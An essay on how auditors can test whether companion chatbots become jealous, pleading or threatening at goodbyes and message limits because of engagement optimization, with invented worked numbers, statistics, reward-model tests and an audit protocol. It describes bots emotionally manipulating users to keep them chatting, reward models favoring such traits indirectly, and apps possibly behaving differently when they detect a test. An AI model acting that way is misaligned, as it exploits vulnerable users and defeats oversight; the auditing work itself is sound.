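Comparing a bot's responses to real and fictional goodbyes can help separate optimization from imitation of fiction in the training text. In a role-play, the user's character can leave for a war while the user plainly intends to keep writing. A bot imitating fiction would produce a tearful scene there too, but it wouldn't prolong the session, because the user was staying anyway. If the bot pleads much more when the user is really leaving, imitation of fiction is a weaker explanation. The test fails if the bot can't distinguish the two kinds of goodbye.

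Message limits are more informative because they have no equivalent in novels. An auditor could run the same script on free accounts, where users have to pay to continue after fifty messages, and on paid accounts with no limit. If quarrels cluster between messages 40 and 50 on the free accounts only, something in the product connects the quarrels to the limit.

If a bot's quarrels are timed to the message limit, the cause is more likely to be an instruction than a reward model. A model that reads only the conversation can't easily learn to time a quarrel to a limit that isn't in its input. Irvine and colleagues report that Chai's reward models worked best with the last 256 tokens of a chat, which is fewer than 200 words and too little text to count messages. A pattern tied precisely to the limit would therefore suggest that someone passed the message count to the bot or wrote code to use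 it.

A lapsed subscription can also mislead the auditor because an app may give nonpaying users a cheaper model. The auditor needs a third account that never subscribed. If the bot treats the lapsed account the same way as the never-subscribed account, the cheaper model is enough to explain the behavior. If the bot pleads more with the lapsed account than with either of the others, the lapse itself affects the bot's behavior.

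### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor runs scripted chats on a companion app and on a baseline model with the same persona. Raters mark a chat as volatile if the bot's reply contains an accusation, plea or threat that the user's message didn't call for.

| | Goodbyes | Other moments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Baseline | 18% | 9% | 9 points |

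The excess volatility at goodbyes is

(30 − 10) − (18 − 9) = 11 points

The raw 30% proves little because most of it also appears in the baseline. Of the 30 points, 9 are the baseline's ordinary volatility, 9 are its added volatility at goodbyes, and 1 is the app's extra volatility at other times. Only the remaining 11 are specific to this app at goodbyes. The audit in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* supplies only the top-left cell, so nobody can do this subtraction for the real apps.

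The subtraction can mislead in both directions. If the app were volatile in 40% of goodbyes and 20% of other moments, the excess would still be 11 points, but the app's rate would double at goodbyes, just as the baseline's does. That app would be more volatile in general. In the original example, the app's rate triples while the baseline's doubles, so the excess appears whether the auditor subtracts or divides.

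Selection can also raise volatility at all moments. If the app had 30% at goodbyes and 21% at other moments, it would be 12 points above the baseline at both, so the excess would be zero. An auditor should therefore report the gap between app and baseline at each moment as well as the excess.

Even if the excess is real, an auditor can't tell from it alone what caused it. A hidden instruction to discourage users from leaving would produce the same 11-point excess if the baseline's prompt lacked that instruction.

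### How many chats, and with how many characters?

The excess combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. With n independent chats in each cell, its standard error is

SE = √(Σ p(1 − p)/n)

where the sum runs over the four percentages, written as fractions. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval:

| Chats per cell | Margin | Plausible excess |
|---|---|---|
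| 100 | ±14.3 points | −3 to 25 |
| 200 | ±10.1 points | 1 to 21 |
| 1,000 | ±4.5 points | 6 to 16 |

With 200 chats per cell, the number of goodbyes per app in the farewell audit, the auditor could barely rule out zero.

Repeated chats with one character make this worse, because a possessive character tends to be possessive every time. Let ρ measure how alike chats with the same character are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. With m chats per character, the number of chats that count as independent is the total divided by

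1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 200 chats in a cell come from twenty characters with ten chats each, and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8 and the 200 chats are equivalent to about 71 independent chats. The margin grows to about 17 points, so the excess could be anywhere from −6 to 28. Adding more chats with the same twenty characters would never provide the equivalent of more than 100 independent chats. If all 200 chats were with a single character, they would be equivalent to about five.

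Those figures assume different characters in each cell. Where the app allows custom characters, the auditor should use the same ones in all four cells, which cancels out much of the effect of their fixed temperaments. An auditor asking about only one character can run many chats with it, but the results won't generalize to the whole app.

### Choosing a baseline

The best baseline is the company's own bot just before the selection step, but an outsider has to build a substitute. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a similar substitute, a companion based on GPT-4.1 with a short prompt that told it to listen and respond without excessively long replies. The study compared people's experience of this bot over four weeks with their experience of their own companions. It measured users' feelings about the bots, so it provides a design for a baseline but no volatility rates.

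Outsiders often don't know which model an app runs on, and Character.AI has changed its models. In that case, the auditor can compare the app with several plausible models. Suppose goodbyes raise volatility by 20 points in the app and by 4, 9 and 15 points in three candidate models. The app's excess is then 16, 11 or 5 points, which is positive whichever of the three it runs on. If a fourth candidate showed a rise of 22 points, the excess would be −2, and the auditor would have to identify the model before concluding anything. None of the candidates would include the company's fine-tuning on novels or chats, so that fine-tuning could explain even a consistent excess.

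The comparison is harder to interpret when the company kept a prompt because it tested well. If the baseline gets the same prompt, the prompt will make it jealous too, and the test will miss the prompt's effect. If the baseline gets a plain persona, the auditor can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training. Running the baseline both ways separates them. Suppose the app's rate at goodbyes is 30%, and the baseline's is 18% with the plain persona and 28% with the app's real prompt. The prompt then accounts for ten of the twelve percentage points between the baseline and the app.

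If the company saved the drafts of the prompt it rejected, the auditor can run them to learn why it kept this one. If the bot is calm on the rejected drafts and they drew fewer messages, the jealousy came from selecting prompts by that metric. Someone at the company chose the jealousy if the bot is equally jealous on every draft.

### Changes over time and differences between users

When a company changes the metric it optimizes, auditors can compare the bot's behavior before and after. This comparison is harder to interpret when an update bundles several changes, as GPT-4o's did. A new model, a safety filter and a new reward may all arrive on the same day. Auditors also tend to start measuring when complaints peak, and if the peak was partly due to chance, complaints will fall even if the bot stays the same.

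An auditor can test whether a change of metric altered the bot's behavior by sending the same script every week, starting before anyone complains, and predicting which behaviors will change. The farewell experiments suggest that if a company switches from optimizing message counts to optimizing thirty-day retention, its bot should respond to goodbyes with fewer pleas and less role-played arm-grabbing, but just as many curiosity hooks. A new model would be unlikely to produce exactly that pattern by accident, though a safety filter might. Another app that uses the same underlying model and hasn't changed its metric would be a useful control.

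The auditor can also check whether volatility is concentrated among the users whose engagement it increases. Williams and colleagues compared a trained model's replies to two users whose descriptions differed only in character traits. An audit of a companion bot could similarly give two accounts the same history, except that one user mentions having no close friends, and then send the same news of a rival from both.

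A difference between the two accounts wouldn't prove that training had targeted lonely users. A model without engagement training might also treat them differently, because lonely characters get different replies in fiction, so the auditor needs to test the same pair of accounts on such a model. To link the difference to engagement, the auditor also has to know whether accusations make lonely users chat more. Company logs show only a correlation, so a trial that blocked accusations for randomly chosen users in each group would give a better answer.

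The same reasoning applies to tactics, where the −0.8 rank correlation from the farewell figures counts against simple tuning for messages.

### Matched pairs

If the auditor can run the reward model, a more direct test is to score pairs of calm and volatile replies that are otherwise closely matched. Without matching, jealous replies from the logs may be longer, better written or from more romantic chats than calm ones, and any of those differences could affect the scores.

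A language model can write the pairs by turning each jealous reply into a calm one, but it tends to change other things too, such as fixing typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. They turn the calm version back into a jealous one and compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original:

effect = average of [R(jealous rewrite of the calm rewrite) − R(calm rewrite)]

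where R is the reward model's score. For example, suppose a jealous reply full of typos scores 5.0. Its calm rewrite, with the typos fixed, scores 5.3, and the jealous rewrite of that scores 5.4. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that jealousy costs 0.3 points. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, shows that it gains 0.1.

The method assumes that rewriting a reply causes the same unintended changes in both directions. This may not hold for jealousy, because a model asked to make a reply jealous will probably also make it more vivid. The auditor should add a third version that is vivid without jealousy, such as an excited story about the bot's day. If that version scores as high as the jealous one, the reward model favors vividness.

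The auditor also cannot assume which way a reward model is biased. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct math answers written at about 170 words and again at about 480. An older model favored the long versions, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that the effects of altered inputs varied widely across 26 reward models. The auditor should therefore test each pair in several wordings and treat a result for one company's reward model as weak evidence about another's.

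For Chai's released models, the pairs also have to be short. If the user mentioned a boyfriend 300 words earlier, the mention would fall outside the reward model's input, and the model would score the accusation as if nothing had prompted it.

### When jealousy rides along

Even if a reward model scores the more jealous reply lower in every matched pair, training with it can still make a bot more jealous. This happens if the bot's jealous drafts usually have other qualities that raise their total score above that of its other drafts.

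Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a harmless trait, the use of the word "AI". They trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word and its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. When they used the reward model to choose among sixteen drafts, the share of replies containing the word rose from 20% to 60%. With reinforcement learning, the share reached nearly 100%.

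The researchers then tried four independent reward models, all of which preferred the version without "AI" in matched pairs. Choosing the best draft still made the word more common, because the drafts containing it were better in other ways. The increase disappeared when they made the two kinds of answer about equally good, but a small difference in quality brought it back, and the share rose from 11% to 33%.

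Hahm and colleagues built their model to behave this way, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces the same link. It is at least plausible for companion bots, because a bot that learned to write from novels may produce its most vivid lines when a character is jealous, and users may reply more to vivid lines.

The trait can also spread to other models through preference data. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models for two ordinary models on preferences collected from the engineered one. After reinforcement learning, the word's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one ordinary model and from 11% to 15% in the other. A companion bot might likewise become volatile if its reward model was trained on a volatile bot's chats.

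An auditor therefore needs to score natural drafts as well as matched pairs:

| Jealous version wins in matched pairs? | Choosing the top-scoring draft increases jealousy? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reward model favors jealousy itself |
| No | Yes | Jealousy rides along with something else |
| Yes | No | Jealous drafts are rare, or worse in other ways |
| No | No | This step doesn't select for jealousy |

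In the second row, lowering the score for jealous words may not help. The auditor has to find out what the jealousy is riding on. For length, Fein and colleagues offer a way to do this. They find the direction p, with length 1, that separates long answers from short ones in the reward model's internal state h, and replace h with

h − (p · h)p

which removes that direction. If jealous drafts stop winning after this change, length was carrying them. The method worked for length and for expressions of uncertainty, but sycophancy resisted it, and vividness may too.

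### Removing the engagement signal

The most direct test is to remove the engagement metric and see whether the volatility falls. If the app uses best-of-N sampling, the auditor can compare the drafts it sent with drafts chosen at random from its logs. If engagement training changed the bot's weights, someone has to retrain it from the same starting point without the engagement reward.

An auditor who relies on saved drafts will probably underestimate the effect of selection. If selection led the app to send an accusation on Monday, every draft on Tuesday follows a quarrel, so even randomly chosen drafts will be more heated than they would have been without selection. Fresh conversations avoid this problem because the auditor can leave selection off from the first message.

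In a live test, differences in reply speed and character choice could also affect the results. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%, and two seconds by about 6%. Turning off a reward model could make replies faster, so users might chat more and receive more accusations in total even if each reply were calmer. The company could add a delay to keep the speeds equal. Users in Chai's retention test could also choose their own characters. If one version led people to choose more volatile characters, the replies would differ for that reason too, so the auditor should also compare users who picked the same characters.

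Retraining twice on the same data can give slightly different bots, so the auditor needs several runs with the engagement metric and several without it. Even if volatility doesn't fall when the metric is removed, the metric may still have contributed. If a company rewards both message counts and session length, removing only one could change nothing because the other rewards the same replies, so the auditor would have to remove both together.

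### Simulating a long relationship

Most of these tests need scripted users who stay for weeks, and little guidance on running them has been published. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University project in which Hong Shen, Maarten Sap and two colleagues are studying how attachments to chatbots develop. They are reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and exploring simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-played users, which developers might eventually use to test a bot before release. The announcement describes the project's aims but gives no protocol or results. Court records should help make the scripts realistic, but they can't show how common a behavior is, because users who have good experiences rarely sue.

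Juneja and Lomidze (2026) come closest to a working protocol in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They built nine simulated users with conditions such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and had a clinical psychologist review them. Because apps often treat new accounts differently, each simulated user first had getting-to-know-you conversations with Replika, set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. The users then went through scenarios of up to 15 turns, including one about infidelity. A second model checked each message and sent it back for rewriting if it was out of character.

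A classifier found anger and annoyance each in fewer than 1% of Replika's 1,674 replies. This is some evidence that Replika isn't generally hostile, but weak evidence about jealousy. The classifier has 28 emotion categories, none of them jealousy, and the researchers counted only the strongest emotion in each reply. The classifier might well label "Why do you have another man?" as curiosity, which was the most common category at 39.8%. All the accounts were paid, so the audit couldn't test the effects of message limits or lapsed subscriptions.

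*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used shorter conversations, of at most ten turns. But its software can rewind a conversation, so an auditor of a companion bot could send a goodbye, then go back and send an ordinary message from the same point. Rewinding works for models reached through an API but usually not for apps.

Real chat histories could show what a long relationship looks like, but few of them are long. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed donated Character.AI and Replika chats. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the average history covered 92 days, but the median covered only about two and a half hours. The paper also found signs of emotional overreliance in 63% of the conversations analyzed but in only 10% of users' messages. Although it studied users' behavior rather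 than the bots', the same problem applies to volatility, because an auditor who samples single replies could easily miss a pattern that shows up in most relationships.

The simulated user also needs to be the same for the app and the baseline, because small differences in setup can have large effects. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same model, prompts and settings to play the user for every chatbot it tests. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), giving an automated auditor transcripts to work from multiplied the odds of eliciting reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) by between 15 and 70, depending on the models involved. If only the app's auditor had read users' complaints, much of the app's apparent excess volatility over the baseline could come from the complaints.

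Labeling creates a similar risk. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge who labels both sides of a conversation together may base both sets of labels on one judgment. For example, a judge who has decided that a bot is jealous may then see the user as innocent. Chu and colleagues avoided this by labeling users and bots in separate passes.

Taken together, these lessons suggest the following protocol:

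1. Before collecting data, define an accusation, a plea and a threat, and choose the moments to compare.
2. Write at least a hundred plain characters and install each one in the app and in several baseline models.
3. Run the same simulated users on all of them for several weeks, with realistic gaps between sessions and several user profiles.
4. On randomly chosen days, add a goodbye, a rival, a message limit or a lapsed subscription. On others, add emotional news with no commercial importance, such as a sick parent.
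5. Have raters who don't know the source of each chat label the bot's messages for volatility and, separately, the user's messages for provocation.
6. Calculate the excess for each moment and user profile, with margins that allow for repeated chats with one character.
7. Repeat a short fixed script every week to catch changes between versions.
8. If the company cooperates, score matched pairs and natural drafts, then remove the engagement signal.

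An app might still behave differently when an account looks like a test. Its software could flag accounts that reply within a second at all hours, or the model could detect that the user writes like another model. To check, the auditor can make some accounts obvious tests and others as lifelike as possible, with typing errors and irregular hours. If volatility falls as the accounts become more obvious, the audit probably underestimates the volatility that real users see. If the baseline shows the same drop, the underlying model is a more likely cause of it than anything the company did. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the app treats tests and real users alike, because even the most lifelike accounts may have looked like a test.

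### Combining the evidence

None of these tests is decisive alone, so the auditor has to combine them. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one explanation over another:

ratio = P(result if selection raised volatility) / P(result if it did not)

A ratio above 1 favors selection, and one below 1 counts against it. If the tests are independent, the auditor multiplies the ratios by the prior odds, which are the odds of selection estimated before the tests.

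Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. The app shows an excess at goodbyes, with a ratio of 3. Volatility rose after the company changed its reward model, with a ratio of 4. But the reward model shows no preference for jealousy in matched pairs, with a ratio of 0.5. The result is

1/3 × 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1, so the probability that selection raised the app's volatility is about 67%.

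The matched-pair ratio is only mildly unfavorable to selection because selection can favor jealousy indirectly, by rewarding another trait that tends to occur with it. For example, reward models might show no preference in 80% of cases where selection isn't responsible, 10% where it rewards jealousy directly, and 70% where it favors jealousy indirectly. If the two kinds of selection are equally common, the chance of seeing no preference under selection is 40%, so the ratio is 40/80, or 0.5. An auditor who overlooked indirect selection would use 10/80, or 0.125, and end with odds of 1 to 2 that selection is responsible.

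The tests are not independent if one fact could explain several results. Suppose the company switched to a more dramatic underlying model in the same update that changed its reward model. The new underlying model could produce both the excess at goodbyes and the rise between versions. Once the auditor has counted the excess, the rise adds less evidence, perhaps a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, and the final odds drop to 0.75, or 3 to 4. Using the same batch of chats for two tests causes a similar problem, because an unrepresentative batch distorts both results.

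"Not selection" also covers several explanations. Suppose 60% of bots shaped by selection show an excess at goodbyes, as do 60% of bots instructed to keep users talking and 10% of the rest. If a fifth of the bots not shaped by selection have such an instruction, the chance of an excess without selection is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, which gives the ratio of 60% / 20% = 3. If the auditor then reads the prompt and finds no such instruction, the ratio for the same excess rises to 60% / 10% = 6.

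Auditors have to choose these ratios by judgment, because measuring them would require a collection of companion bots whose volatility has known causes, including some trained on engagement, and nobody appears to have built one yet. An auditor should therefore publish the ratios and show how much the conclusion depends on them. If each of the first two ratios were half as large, the odds would change from 2 to 1 in favor of selection to 2 to 1 against it.
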